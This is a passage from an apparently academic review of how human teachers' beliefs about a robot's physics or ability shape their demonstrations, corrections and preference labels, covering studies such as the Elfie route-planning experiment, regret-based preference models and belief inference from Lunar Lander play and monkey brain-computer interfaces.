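The restocking teachers often corrected too much. When the robot went off course, they could push the arm back to a part of the path it had already learned, and it would carry on from there. Many instead kept guiding the arm until the end of the task, and five of them mentioned this in their comments. One participant wrote, "Potentially, I would have to re-demonstrate everything to the robot if it fails." This belief was false. It wasted the teachers' time and gave them more chances to introduce errors into parts of the task that the robot had already learned. Some teachers may have understood that they could let go early but found it hard to judge when.

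### Practice, experts and current robot models

People handle robots better with practice. The drone pilots crashed often on their first flight, most improved significantly by the second, and by the third the researchers could no longer distinguish the groups by their times. People who guide a robot arm by hand over several sessions also tend to become faster and more successful, though a few hardly improve. Saran and colleagues tracked where people looked while guiding an arm and found that both beginners and experts mostly watched the objects they were handling. Beginners looked at the gripper more than experts did, possibly because they were struggling to move it.

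It is less certain that practice alone corrects people's beliefs about what the robot learns. Moorman, Gopalan and colleagues, in *Investigating the Impact of Experience on a User's Ability*, took 28 people through four kinds of task, including packing boxes and setting a table. The participants got better at breaking unfamiliar tasks into reusable steps. But they watched a video of an expert's solution after each kind of task, which may have helped them more than the practice did. They also never saw the robot act on their demonstrations, which is how a teacher working alone would have to discover a mistaken belief.

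Operators' habits matter to current robot models because these models learn from large collections of human demonstrations. Vision-language-action models, for example, turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) notes that people who collect data for them often find out only whether an attempt succeeded. An operator who scrapes a carton along the edge of a shelf but still gets it into place will hear that the attempt succeeded, and has no reason to do it differently. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, the feedback is quick and clear but teaches the wrong lesson. Thousands of such attempts would give the model consistent examples of scraping the shelf.

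The controls may cause some of what looks like poor skill. *Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that movements that are awkward to make through an interface tend to be degraded in the data, and that the trained policy may inherit the flaws. In that study, operators could trigger ready-made movements for difficult parts of a task, and the policy learned to trigger them too. Policies trained on these demonstrations did better than those trained on unaided demonstrations.

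They add that this comparison is hard to make fair, because an expert who knows and uses the system may not give unbiased demonstrations without it. An operator who expects to do badly without the ready-made movements may put in less effort or try a simpler path. The recordings would then reflect both that expectation and the controls, and viewers couldn't separate their effects.

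## Randomised experiments that change what teachers believe

An experimenter can separate the effect of a teacher's expectations from that of the controls by changing only the expectations. Shaheen, West and Zhang changed people's beliefs about the ground an agent walks on, and Dandekar and colleagues changed beliefs about how well a car drives. In both studies, the new beliefs changed people's feedback. Rea and Young changed beliefs about a robot's body, which affected how people drove it, but only inconsistently.

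### An elf, a cookie and two descriptions of the ground

Shaheen and colleagues asked 211 people to help plan routes for a character, Elfie the Elf, who had to cross a map full of holes to reach a cookie. Everyone first saw two scenes, one with dry yellow grass and one with ice and snow. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one scene. As a baseline, people rated how likely Elfie was to slip on two planned routes, one beside the cliff edges and one away from them, and drew some routes of their own.

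Participants then read a message with more information, also assigned at random. The safe version described the ground as stable and the cliff edges as completely safe, while the danger version described extremely slippery tiles that sloped towards the cliffs. Both described tiles away from the edges as always safe. Participants then rated the cliff-edge route again from 1 to 5, and the researchers used this second rating to measure belief.

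After that, people gave feedback in three games, in random order. In the comparison game, they chose between two routes, one planned for firm ground and the other for ground where a tile beside a hole causes a slip one time in three. In the correction game, they dragged points on an existing route. In the intervention game, they placed up to five obstacles, and Elfie followed the route to each obstacle and replanned from there. This is milder than a real off switch because Elfie always ends up with a complete route. In the last two games, three of the five starting routes did not fit the scene, which discouraged people from approving everything.

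Participants never saw Elfie carry out a plan. Watching the elf cross an icy edge ten times without slipping might have changed their beliefs partway through, and the researchers would not have known which belief each answer reflected.

To score all three games on one scale, the researchers used dynamic time warping, a way of measuring how far apart two paths are even when one takes more steps. Each person's score in a game was

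caution = (d_stable + 125 − d_slippery) / 2

Here d_stable is the average distance between the person's routes and routes planned for firm ground, d_slippery is the same for slippery ground, and 125 is the distance between a straight path and one that follows the edge of the map. Someone whose routes were 90 away from the firm-ground routes and 30 away from the slippery-ground ones would score 92.5. With the distances reversed, the score would be 32.5.

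The safe message made people's feedback much bolder, although everyone had the same goal. The study's estimates add up to a shift of about one standard deviation in each of the two scenes.

### How much of the effect went through belief

A message can change feedback without changing what anyone believes about the ground. Shaheen and colleagues therefore used *mediation analysis*, which splits an effect into a part that passes through an intermediate step and a part that doesn't. Kisbu-Sakarya, MacKinnon and colleagues give the example of a health programme that improves people's eating by changing the social norms around food (*Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables*, 2020). In Elfie's case, the message corresponds to the programme, the slip rating to the norms, and the feedback to the eating.

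The analysis fits two equations (the baseline measures also went in, as controls):

belief = constant + a × message

feedback = constant + b × belief + c′ × message

The *indirect effect* is a × b, because the message changes belief by a and each unit of belief changes feedback by b. The *direct effect*, c′, is the difference in feedback between people who read different messages but gave the same slip rating.

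| | Grassy scene | Icy scene |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the safe message on rated risk (a) | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Effect of rated risk on caution (b) | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect, with 95% interval | −0.593 (−0.920 to −0.292) | −0.327 (−0.547 to −0.149) |
| Direct effect (c′) | −0.475 | −0.662 |

Effects are in standard deviations. On grass, the safe message lowered rated risk by about 1.3, and each unit of rated risk was associated with 0.45 more caution, so the change in belief accounts for a drop in caution of about 0.59. This is 56% of the total effect on grass, compared with 33% on ice. Both intervals exclude zero. The two indirect effects may not differ, because the interval for their difference, −0.641 to 0.102, includes zero.

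### What chance assigned, and what it didn't

Participants were randomly assigned to messages, so the message must have caused the difference in feedback. The split between direct and indirect effects is less certain, because beliefs were not randomly assigned. As Kisbu-Sakarya and colleagues explain, a person's value on the intermediate variable, here belief, is partly their own response to the treatment. Two people who read the same message may rate the edge differently because one is more timid, and timid people may take the long way round whatever they believe about the tiles.

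Suppose that, among people who read the same message, timidity correlated at 0.6 with both the slip rating and the caution score, and that belief had no effect on feedback. The analysis would still give a b of roughly 0.36, about the same as on ice. But 0.6 is a strong correlation, and the baseline measures should have removed some of the differences in timidity. So this possibility is more a reason to doubt the exact size of the indirect effect than its existence.

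No check on the data can completely rule out an unmeasured common cause of the intermediate step and the outcome. *Causal mediation and sensitivity analysis for mixed-scale data* calls the assumption that researchers have measured every such cause "unfalsifiable". The danger message may itself create a common cause. For example, it might make the planning feel harder, and people who find a task hard might both rate it as riskier and play safe. Shaheen and colleagues say they did not examine difficulty. In simulations, Kisbu-Sakarya and colleagues found that leaving out a common cause of this kind biased the estimates whichever method they used.

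Another flaw has the opposite effect. A single rating from 1 to 5 measures belief crudely, which makes b look smaller than it is. If only 70% of the variation in ratings among people who read the same message reflected real differences in belief, correcting for this would raise the indirect effect on grass from 0.59 to about 0.85 and cut the direct effect from 0.48 to about 0.22. Some of the "direct" effect may therefore come through beliefs that the rating didn't capture.

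Participants may also have been obeying the messages. Shaheen and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the ground rather than telling people which route to take, but the safe message opens with "Relax" and the danger message with "BE CAREFUL!", which are both advice about how to act. A participant who wanted to please the researchers could rate the edge as dangerous and avoid it without forming any belief about the tiles. The warning could also have made a fall seem worse rather than more likely, in which case a reward learner would be right to infer a larger penalty for falling.

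A follow-up could test for obedience by telling people the risk of a fall without giving advice. In the earlier cliff-edge example, the better path changes when that risk passes 1 in 27. If people who read "1 in 100" took the edge and people who read "1 in 10" avoided it, obedience would be a poor explanation, because neither number indicates which route the researcher prefers.

### Would another kind of feedback help?

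Shaheen and colleagues found no detectable difference between the three games in either the effect of belief on feedback or the direct effect of the message. They therefore found no sign that engineers could avoid the effects of teachers' false beliefs by asking for corrections instead of comparisons.

That doesn't show that the games are equally vulnerable, because a study of this size could miss a moderate difference. All three games also asked people to judge a whole route on a flat map, with no time pressure and no robot to push. By contrast, someone who pushes a robot's arm away from a table edge can feel how the arm responds. The safest reading is that changing the form of the question doesn't remove the problem when the teacher is still planning in their head.

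The one sign of drift was in the icy scene, where people were slightly more cautious in their first game than in their third, by 0.17 of a standard deviation. They had received no new information about the ground in between, so this could be fatigue or a fading first impression.

The participants were also a narrow group. Nearly all had ties to Arizona State University, 81% were undergraduates, and their average age was 20. About 71% had little or no familiarity with AI, so most were non-experts in the sense relevant to robot teaching. People other than students probably also act on what they believe about slippery ground, but older people or people with more experience of ice might be harder to persuade with a few sentences.

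More importantly, no one in the study held a *false* belief, because the ground in Elfie's world had only the properties the message gave it. The researchers also did not train an agent on the answers. They showed that feedback depends on the teacher's T, but the harm comes when a learner interprets that feedback using a different T, as in the cliff example.

### Two ways to judge a clip

Dandekar and colleagues studied a different belief, about how well the agent will act after training. Their account builds on two earlier formulas for how people compare recordings.

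In the *partial-return* model, the teacher adds up the rewards in each clip and tends to pick the clip with the higher total:

P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

R₁ and R₂ are the two totals. This is the noisy-rational model applied to finished recordings, and most RLHF methods have used it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that it ignores where a clip ends. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall it hasn't yet hit, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The scrape lowers the second clip's total, but the coming crash isn't counted in the first's, so the model predicts that people will prefer the first clip.

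They propose a *regret* model instead. The regret of a step is the value lost by taking that action rather than the best one available:

regret of a step = V*(s) − Q*(s,a)

The stars mean that the agent acts perfectly from then on. A clip's regret is the sum of the regret at each step, and the teacher tends to prefer the clip with less regret. Suppose an agent is five steps from a goal and loses 1 point per step. A clip of two steps towards the goal and a clip of two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose each clip 50% of the time. The first clip has no regret, but the second has a regret of 4 because it leaves the agent seven steps from the goal instead of three. The regret model therefore predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

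Knox and colleagues compared the formulas on real choices by people recruited online. The clips came from a delivery game on a grid, where reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and crossing each cell of road lost a small amount. The regret model predicted people's choices better and tended to produce better policies when the researchers used it to learn from those choices.

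They also proved that preferences based on regret can reveal more about what the teacher wants than preferences based only on results. For example, a gamble might win 11 points half the time and lose 10 otherwise, while a safe option is worth 0. The gamble is the better choice because it averages 0.5 points. If the prize were 9, the gamble would average −0.5 and the safe option would be better. In both cases, a teacher who judges only by results and makes no mistakes ranks a win above the safe option and the safe option above a loss, so a learner could not work out whether to gamble from any number of these comparisons. A teacher who judges by regret prefers whichever decision was right, so their answers change when the prize drops from 11 to 9.

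But that teacher has to know the odds. Someone who thought the gamble won only 40% of the time would value it at −1.6 with the prize of 11, and would mark the right decision as a mistake. A teacher who judges by results needs no belief about the odds, because the clip shows what happened. So the labels that are more informative about a teacher's goals also depend more on the teacher's beliefs. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, and that this assumption will be less accurate for people with less expertise.

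### The labeller's forecast of the agent

The regret model also assumes that the agent will act perfectly after the clip ends. Dandekar and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model, the labeller (the person comparing the clips) judges each action by its value if the agent goes on to act as well as the labeller *expects* it to. This expectation affects the judgement through V, as in the earlier cliff road example.

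In an invented example, arriving by the fast road along the cliff is worth 6, arriving by the slow road 2, and going over the edge −100. A labeller who expects perfect driving compares 6 with 2 and prefers the clip of the car turning onto the fast road 98% of the time. But if the trained car will go over the edge on one fast-road trip in ten, the expected value of the fast road is 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 100 = −4.6, and a labeller who knew this would almost always prefer the slow road. The preference switches to the slow road when the failure rate exceeds about 3.8%.

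Underestimating the agent also does harm, though less with these numbers. If the car will fail on one trip in a hundred, the fast road is worth 4.9 points. A labeller who expects one failure in ten will steer it onto the slow road, making it lose 2.9 points per trip, compared with the 6.6 lost when a labeller expects perfection from the worse driver.

The right belief is also hard to form because it concerns an agent that doesn't exist yet. The labeller sees clips from partway through training, or from another driver, and has to guess how the finished agent will drive.

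### A limit on the damage

Dandekar and colleagues prove a theorem about how much a mismatch between the labeller's beliefs and an ideal set of beliefs can cost. They bound the loss in the final policy by

δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount on later rewards and δ measures the mismatch at a single step. With γ = 0.9, the bound is ten times δ, and with γ = 0.99 it is a hundred times δ. This is a limit on the worst case, so the usual loss could be far smaller.

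The factor 1/(1 − γ) comes from adding up small losses. Compare the trained policy with a better one. Let the agent follow the better policy for one step and its own trained policy from then on, and suppose that this never gains more than δ, wherever the agent starts. Following the better policy for a second step can then add at most another γδ, because the second step counts for less. Continuing forever gives

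δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ / (1 − γ)

This argument needs δ to limit the gains as measured by the *trained policy's* values, since the agent goes back to its trained policy after each switch. Dandekar and colleagues define δ on the labeller's believed values but then use it in their proof to bound the trained policy's values, which isn't valid in general. On the cliff road, a labeller who expects perfect driving thinks that choosing the fast road loses nothing, but it loses 6.6 for the car that fails one time in ten.

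The step holds if we also assume that the labeller's value for every action is within ε of its value under the trained policy. A choice that loses at most δ by the labeller's values then loses at most δ + 2ε by the trained policy's, and the bound becomes (δ + 2ε)/(1 − γ). More accurate beliefs still give a tighter guarantee, but a small δ is not enough if the labeller's estimates are far from the truth.

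### Simulated labellers

Dandekar and colleagues also simulated labellers with different beliefs about an agent's ability. The labellers compared the agent's behaviour on grids, and the researchers trained agents on these comparisons. Labellers were often wrong to assume that the agent would act perfectly, an assumption built into the regret model.

Some combinations of believed and actual ability did not follow the expected pattern, in which the closest match between the two produces the best agent. The road example suggests two reasons why this can happen without contradicting the theory. One is that a wrong belief may not change the labeller's preference. A labeller who expects no failures and one who correctly expects failures on 2% of trips both prefer the fast road, so they teach the agent the same thing.

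The other is that a wrong belief can produce less noisy labels. If the true failure rate is 3.3%, the fast road is worth 2.5 and the slow one 2. Because the two are nearly equal, a well-informed labeller prefers the fast road only 62% of the time, and a majority of five such labels would favour the slow road 28% of the time. A labeller who expects perfect driving picks the fast road 98% of the time, and so identifies the better road more reliably when there are few labels. The advantage disappears with more labels, and would become a disadvantage if the car were a slightly worse driver.

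### The driving study

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether real people's preferences depend on such beliefs. They primed some participants to see a driving agent as safe and others to see it as unsafe, and gave a control group no priming. The preferences of the two primed groups differed from each other, but neither group's preferences differed detectably from the control group's.

It is not surprising that the study detected no difference from the control group. If the control group's beliefs lay halfway between those of the two primed groups, each primed group would differ from it by only half as much as they differed from each other, and detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people. But without that comparison, the study can't show whether reassurance made people bolder, warnings made them more cautious, or both.

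The selection of answers is a bigger concern. The researchers kept only answers given with high confidence. People stated their confidence after the priming, so the priming could have affected which answers stayed in the analysis. Suppose that half of each group prefers the risky drive and that the priming changes only people's confidence. In the group that expects a safe driver, 60% of those who prefer the risky drive are very confident, compared with 40% of those who prefer the cautious one. In the other group, these figures are reversed. Of the remaining answers, 60% in the first group and 40% in the second would favour the risky drive, although the groups have identical preferences.

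There is no particular reason to think this happened, and discarding careless answers is a sensible aim. But randomisation protects a comparison only if the researchers keep the groups that chance created. Confidence is also a doubtful guide to which answers are good, as Kahneman and Tversky's work on the illusion of validity suggests. The study supports the claim that capability beliefs affect preferences, but much less firmly than the Elfie study supports the same claim about the ground.

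Priming might also change how people judge a clip without changing what they expect of the driver. Someone who has just read about dangerous driving may pay more attention to near misses. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) shows that researchers can shift people's labels without giving them false beliefs about the task. Every participant learned the true reward function, and the researchers then tried to move their judgements towards partial return or regret by displaying those quantities beside each clip, training people to use them, or rewording the question.

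### Drivers who thought they had changed robots

In both studies so far, people judged plans or recordings. Rea and Young (2023), in *It's not what you think*, changed the expectations of people steering a real robot through a crowded obstacle course from another room. Each participant drove what seemed to be three different prototypes but was the same robot every time.

In the first experiment, 22 people drove with a loose, a medium and a stiff joystick, and were told that each robot responded to the joystick according to its physical design. They rated the robot with the stiff joystick as safer and more durable. They also averaged fewer collisions with the stiff joystick than with the loose one (6.6 compared with 11.4).

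In the second experiment, 21 people kept the same joystick setting but received a specification sheet for each robot, with ratings for balance, toughness, motor power and traction. The sheets changed people's impressions of the robot's speed, weight, power and safety, even though they had driven it for several laps and the researchers asked them to judge from experience. One participant wrote of the supposedly unsafe robot, "I felt like the wind". But collisions hardly changed, averaging 6.0 for the robot rated unsafe, 5.4 for the middle one and 5.8 for the one rated safe, and completion times did not differ detectably.

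The joystick result had another possible explanation, which was that a stiff joystick might simply be easier to use. Rea and Young repeated the first experiment with 18 new people and told them the truth, that only the joystick changed. Collisions rose slightly with stiffness, from 6.3 to 8.2, though not statistically significantly, so ease of use doesn't seem to explain the first result. These people still rated the robot as heavier, safer and more durable when the joystick was stiff. The feel of the controls apparently shaped their impressions despite what they had been told.

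Rea and Young had hoped to make people drive more safely by shaping their beliefs. After comparing the experiments, they concluded that the story about different robots had only made driving worse, perhaps because people were busy trying to interpret the joystick. The averages for the loose joystick support this, with 11.4 collisions among people who heard the story and 6.3 among those who heard the truth. With the stiff joystick, however, people who heard the story had fewer collisions, averaging 6.6 against 8.2. Both comparisons are weak evidence because the experiments used small groups of different people.

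The second experiment is the most informative for learning from demonstrations. It changed people's stated beliefs about the robot but not their driving, at least as measured by collisions and times. This resembles Smith's finding that people who drew a pendulum ball's path wrongly could still catch the ball. A driver who thinks the robot is quick can see its actual speed on the screen and steer by that, whereas a teacher comparing plans for Elfie has only the belief to go on. This may be why the effects were much larger in the planning games, although the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

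This would imply that teachers' beliefs do the most damage when teachers see very little of what the robot does. However, Shaheen and colleagues doubt that watching the robot would always correct a mistaken belief. A teacher who thinks the edge is slippery may never let the robot go near it, and so may never find out whether it is.

### How common are such beliefs?

In each of these studies, the researchers supplied the belief, often in strong terms. Shaheen and colleagues call their contrast between safe and dangerous ground drastic and expect real misconceptions to be subtler. Outside experiments, teachers get their beliefs from the look of the floor, other machines they have used, or films, and many of those beliefs may be true.

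The experiments help to estimate how a false belief affects a teacher's feedback, but not how many teachers hold that belief. A designer needs to know both to decide how much to worry. Suppose a false belief shifts a teacher's feedback by one standard deviation, roughly the size of the effect in the Elfie study. If 5% of teachers hold the belief, the average feedback shifts by 0.05 standard deviations, which a designer might reasonably ignore. If half of them hold it, the average shifts by 0.5.

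The ratings people gave before reading the message about the ground come closest to measuring how often teachers are mistaken, because they show what people assumed from the picture alone. But they can't be scored as right or wrong, since there was no fact about Elfie's ice to check them against. To measure how often teachers are mistaken, researchers would need a robot whose behaviour they already know and people who haven't been told what to expect.

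## Models that infer a teacher's beliefs from behaviour

In a video game, researchers can know exactly how the machine behaves while the players have not been told what to expect. Reddy and colleagues used a moon-landing game to estimate what players believed about its physics, using only the keys they pressed. Gong and Zhang later estimated beliefs from ratings, and a group studying monkeys had already done so from brain activity.

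These researchers could not observe beliefs directly, so they assumed a rule for how beliefs lead to behaviour and searched for the beliefs that best explained the behaviour under that rule. If the rule leaves something out, such as slow reactions, researchers can mistake its effects for those of a belief.

### From actions to believed physics

Inverse reinforcement learning takes the dynamics as given and infers a reward function. Reddy and colleagues instead give people tasks with a known reward, such as landing between two flags, and infer the dynamics under which the people's actions would have been near-optimal.

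The cliff example shows how this works for a single choice. The teacher took the long path in about 800 of 1,000 choices, and a learner that assumed matched dynamics inferred a dislike of 5.4 for the edge tile. A learner that is given the rewards can instead infer the teacher's beliefs. Under the noisy-rational model, a teacher who takes the long path four times as often as the short one must think it is better by 1.39 points, the natural logarithm of 4. The long path is worth 2, so the short one must have seemed to be worth about 0.61. If the teacher believes the chance of a fall is p, the short path seems to be worth 6 − 108p, so p is 0.05, which matches the teacher's actual belief of 1 in 20.

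In a longer task, the value of an action depends on everything the person expects to happen afterwards. Reddy and colleagues handle this with the *soft Bellman equation*:

Q(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s') + γV(s')], with s' drawn from the believed T

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s,a)), summed over the actions available in s

The first line is the earlier formula for an action's value, with the person's beliefs in place of the true dynamics. The second line gives the value of a state to someone who chooses by the noisy-rational rule. A state with two actions worth 6 and 2 is worth 6.02, and a state with two actions worth 6 each is worth 6.69.

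Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists reached the same formula by a different route. In their version, each option also has a small bonus or penalty that varies from one occasion to the next, which the person sees and the researcher doesn't. A second, equally good option adds value because the person can take whichever has the better bonus at the time. On this reading, what looks like noise in people's choices comes from these bonuses and penalties rather than from error.

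The fitting program, which Reddy and colleagues call *inverse soft Q-learning*, adjusts Q and T together to make this cost as small as possible:

cost = −Σ log P(a|s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ(s,a)²

The first sum is small when the actions the person took are likely under Q. In the second, δ(s,a) is the gap between Q(s,a) and the value that the soft Bellman equation gives for the current T, and ρ weights these gaps. Without the second sum, the program could pick any Q that matched the actions, and the actions would not constrain T. Each task has its own reward and therefore its own Q, but all the tasks share one T.

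Ordinary methods for learning dynamics use records of what happened after each action, but these can't show what a person believes, because the state the person expected may never have occurred. Reddy and colleagues' method assumes that beliefs stay fixed while the person is playing, which they consider reasonable for someone who has practised with a system but still finds it hard to control.

### Why the method needs several tasks

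Many different beliefs can explain the same actions. If a person always steers towards the same target, the program can infer that they expected whatever key they pressed to take them straight there. This would fit everything they did without revealing what they really believed. If the target moves, the person may press different keys in the same place, and one set of beliefs has to explain all of those choices.

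A similar remedy works when the reward is unknown. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites recent work showing that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can resolve the ambiguity about what the demonstrator wants.

Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting which beliefs the program could consider. In this version, the person may be wrong about which action has which effect, but must expect an effect that some real action could have:

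believed T(s'|s,a) = Σ true T(s'|s,b) × f(b|s,a), summed over the real actions b

Here f(b|s,a) is the probability that someone who takes action a in state s expects it to do what b really does. On a grid with 49 squares and four moves, the program then considers at most four outcomes for each move instead of 49. The restriction keeps the estimate close to reality, but it also rules out some false beliefs, such as the belief that a robot's wheels will spin in place on a floor where every command really moves the robot.

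Reddy and colleagues tested these ideas on simulated people whose beliefs they had chosen. Some had the four direction keys mixed up, either the same way everywhere or in ways that varied across the grid. The estimates became more accurate as the number of targets rose. The restriction helped when the mix-up was the same everywhere, but its effects were inconsistent when the mix-up varied.

Another simulated person steered a sliding object as if it would stop when the key was released, like the students who expected things to go where they pushed them. The program correctly inferred this belief. In another test, standard inverse reinforcement learning could not learn the right reward from a person who had the keys mixed up, but it succeeded when it used the estimated beliefs instead of the true dynamics. A method that tried to learn the reward and the beliefs at the same time did better than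 chance but much worse than estimating the beliefs first.

### The Lunar Lander study

The study with real people used *Lunar Lander*, a game in which a player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a craft gently between two flags. Twelve people, with an average age of 24, practised for 9 to 18 rounds. They then played 45 rounds with help and 45 without, in an order that varied between people. The flags could be in any of nine places, each of which was a separate task for the program.

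Seven settings, including engine power and game speed, control the game's physics. Reddy and colleagues tested 100 random combinations to find those that best explained how people played. Game speed mattered much more than the other six settings, so they then varied speed alone. A speed slower than the real one best explained the players' actions.

To help a player, the program uses the key they pressed to predict the state they expect next, then takes whichever real action comes closest to producing that state. It does not need the location of the flags to do this. Suppose the lander is descending at 5 metres per second, and a player who believes gravity is weak leaves the engine off, expecting a speed of 5.2 a moment later. If the speed would really be 6 with the engine off and 5.1 with it on, the program fires the engine, because 5.1 is closer to what the player expects.

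People landed successfully significantly more often with this help and crashed significantly less often. If the help had made no difference, differences as consistent as these would occur less than once in 10,000 such studies. Players also went from 18 actions a minute to 84, which let them steady the craft with quick bursts. They rated both versions from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

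| Statement | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| I understood how to complete the task | 6.42 | 6.75 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one for "my actions were carried out". Players felt more in control even though the program often replaced their actions with others. They still crashed often enough that, on average, they disagreed with the statement that they hadn't crashed.

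The program that helped each person had learned from earlier players. Reddy and colleagues later fitted a model to each person's own play and found that it was the same as the model learned from the earlier players. This suggests that the players erred in the same direction, so averaging over more of them would not have removed the error.

### False beliefs, slow reactions or simple plans?

Reddy and colleagues conclude that players acted as if the game were slower than it was. It is less clear that the players *believed* this. The final comparison kept the other six settings at their true values, so it doesn't show that players misjudged speed rather than another setting. Reddy and colleagues themselves write that the players seemed to underestimate gravity.

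Slow reactions could produce similar play. Suppose a lander descends at 10 metres per second and its engine can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 10 metres to stop. A player who knows this but fires 0.3 seconds late starts braking at a height of 7 metres. A player with instant reactions who thinks the engine slows the craft by 7.1 metres per second every second also starts braking at about 7 metres. The method of Reddy and colleagues includes no reaction time, so it would have to attribute both players' late braking to false beliefs.

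Varying the speed could distinguish the late player from the mistaken one. At 5 metres per second, the lander needs 2.5 metres to stop. The late player would start braking at 1 metre, and the mistaken player at about 1.8 metres.

The success of the help doesn't settle the question either, because the help also cut the lander's average speed by 30%, which would give a slow player more time whatever they believed. Players increased to 84 actions a minute with help, so they were physically able to act faster than they did without it. But they may have needed more time to decide what to do when the lander was tumbling.

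People can fail for lack of time. In *RoboDyna* (2026), a set of tests for robots that handle moving objects, 12 people with a background in robotics did the same kinds of task in two ways. On tasks that required predicting an object's path, they succeeded 67% of the time when they acted on the simulated scene directly, but only 27% of the time when they had to work through robot arms. *RoboDyna* attributes the gap to the time it takes to act through the arms. Some of these people may also have held false beliefs about the arms, but they could have done worse without any false beliefs about the moving objects.

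Reddy and colleagues concede that players might instead know the true dynamics perfectly but plan with a simplified version because planning with the true one is too hard. Similarly, a chess player who knows how every piece moves can still lose by looking only two moves ahead.

These explanations may be equally useful to a program that only has to predict the next key press, but they lead to different predictions in other situations. Someone with slow reactions should do well in a slow game, while someone who expects weak gravity should still brake too late. Telling players the true strength of gravity would help only if they were wrong about it. Reddy and colleagues could have checked whether they were by pausing the game and asking them where the lander would be a second later. The players' ratings are a poor substitute for this test, but most players disagreed that their intended actions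 were carried out, which suggests they noticed something was wrong.

### Monkeys steering a cursor by brain activity

Three years earlier, Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, had tested several rival explanations of this kind. Two rhesus monkeys moved a cursor to targets on a screen using signals recorded from the motor cortex, the part of the brain that helps control movement. The researchers had written the rule that turned those signals into cursor movement, so they knew the true dynamics exactly:

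x_t = A x_(t−1) + B u_t + b

Here x_t is the cursor's position and velocity at step t, and u_t is the activity of the recorded neurons. The researchers chose the numbers A, B and b. Each step lasted about 33 milliseconds. The monkeys hit nearly every target, usually in under a second, but the cursor's path sometimes wandered.

Motor researchers think the brain predicts the effects of its own commands because visual feedback is always slightly delayed. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025) calls this predictor an internal model or forward model. The two monkeys seemed to have one, because their commands aimed at the target most accurately when measured from the cursor's current position, even though visual information took at least 100 milliseconds to affect one monkey's commands and 133 milliseconds to affect the other's.

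Golub and colleagues assumed that a monkey always aims straight at the target from where it thinks the cursor is. They then fitted new values of A, B and b to the recorded brain activity to make this assumption hold. Aiming errors would have been about 65% smaller (70% for one monkey and 59% for the other) if the cursor had moved according to these estimated internal models instead of the real rule. This held for attempts not used to fit the models. When the cursor's path wandered, the monkeys seemed to have been aiming correctly for the way they mistakenly believed the cursor moved.

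Golub and colleagues considered whether the monkeys knew the real rule but couldn't produce the right brain activity. This seems unlikely, because the monkeys could move the cursor in almost any direction, with less than a quarter of a degree between the directions they produced. Random noise in the neurons didn't explain the result either. When the researchers simulated monkeys with a correct internal model and realistic noise, the real rule explained the simulated commands better than the estimated model did, the opposite of what they had found in the recordings.

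These checks make the case for a mistaken internal model stronger than it is in the Lunar Lander study, but they depended on recordings from many neurons. When the researchers used only the cursor's movements, the fitted models no longer explained the errors.

Suppose, for example, that two neurons drive the cursor, and its speed is the sum of their activity. Activity of 3 and 1 gives a speed of 4, and so does activity of 1 and 3. If the monkey's internal model counts the first neuron twice and ignores the second, the monkey expects a speed of 6 in the first case and 2 in the second. An observer watching only the cursor sees a speed of 4 both times and cannot tell that the monkey expected anything different. Someone who records a robot's movements has a similar problem, although recordings of the joystick or keys can recover some of the missing information.

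The mismatch stayed about the same as the monkeys practised in ordinary sessions, despite their success. When the researchers changed the rule for one monkey, its internal model moved towards the new rule over many attempts but didn't match it by the end. An operator who completes every task may therefore still have a wrong internal model.

The monkeys were not teaching anyone, and an internal model of this kind may not be a belief that an animal or person could express. Smith's students caught a pendulum ball accurately but drew its path incorrectly. A model estimated from how someone steers a machine may therefore not predict how they would rate a recording of it.

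### Estimating beliefs from ratings

Gong and Zhang worked with ratings and took on a harder problem, in which the learner knows neither what the person wants nor what the person believes. In their example of the robot vacuum that can't grip hardwood, a false belief lowered the rating for sensibly avoiding the living room. A false belief can also raise a rating. If the vacuum gets stuck in that room and slowly cleans the floor, an owner who thinks it is designed to clean one room at a time may rate it highly.

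In their model, a person first imagines what a sensible robot would do, given the person's own goals and beliefs about the robot. The person then rates the real robot by how well it matches:

expected rating = highest rating × (π(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × … × π(aₙ|sₙ))^(1/n)

Each π(a|s) is the probability that the imagined robot would take the real robot's action, and n is the number of steps. Suppose the highest rating is 5. If each of three steps has a probability of 0.9, the rating is 4.5. If the owner expects the robot to enter the living room, and so gives the step that avoids it a probability of only 0.1, the rating drops to 2.2. In a ten-step recording, one such step would lower the rating only to 3.6.

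The learner has to find goals and beliefs that together predict the ratings. The goals are weights, such as how much the person cares about dirt or delay. The beliefs are sets of probabilities for what happens next, one set for each action in each state, so a grid with 49 squares and four moves needs 196 sets. Bayes' rule gives the right answer in principle, but the calculation is too large to do exactly.

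Gong and Zhang therefore use *variational inference*, which approximates the exact answer as closely as possible with a simpler distribution. The program draws possible goals and beliefs from its current distribution, computes how the imagined robot would act under each, and predicts the ratings. It then shifts the distribution towards the goals and beliefs whose predictions best fit the real ratings, while keeping it close to the initial assumptions. It repeats these steps until the distribution settles.

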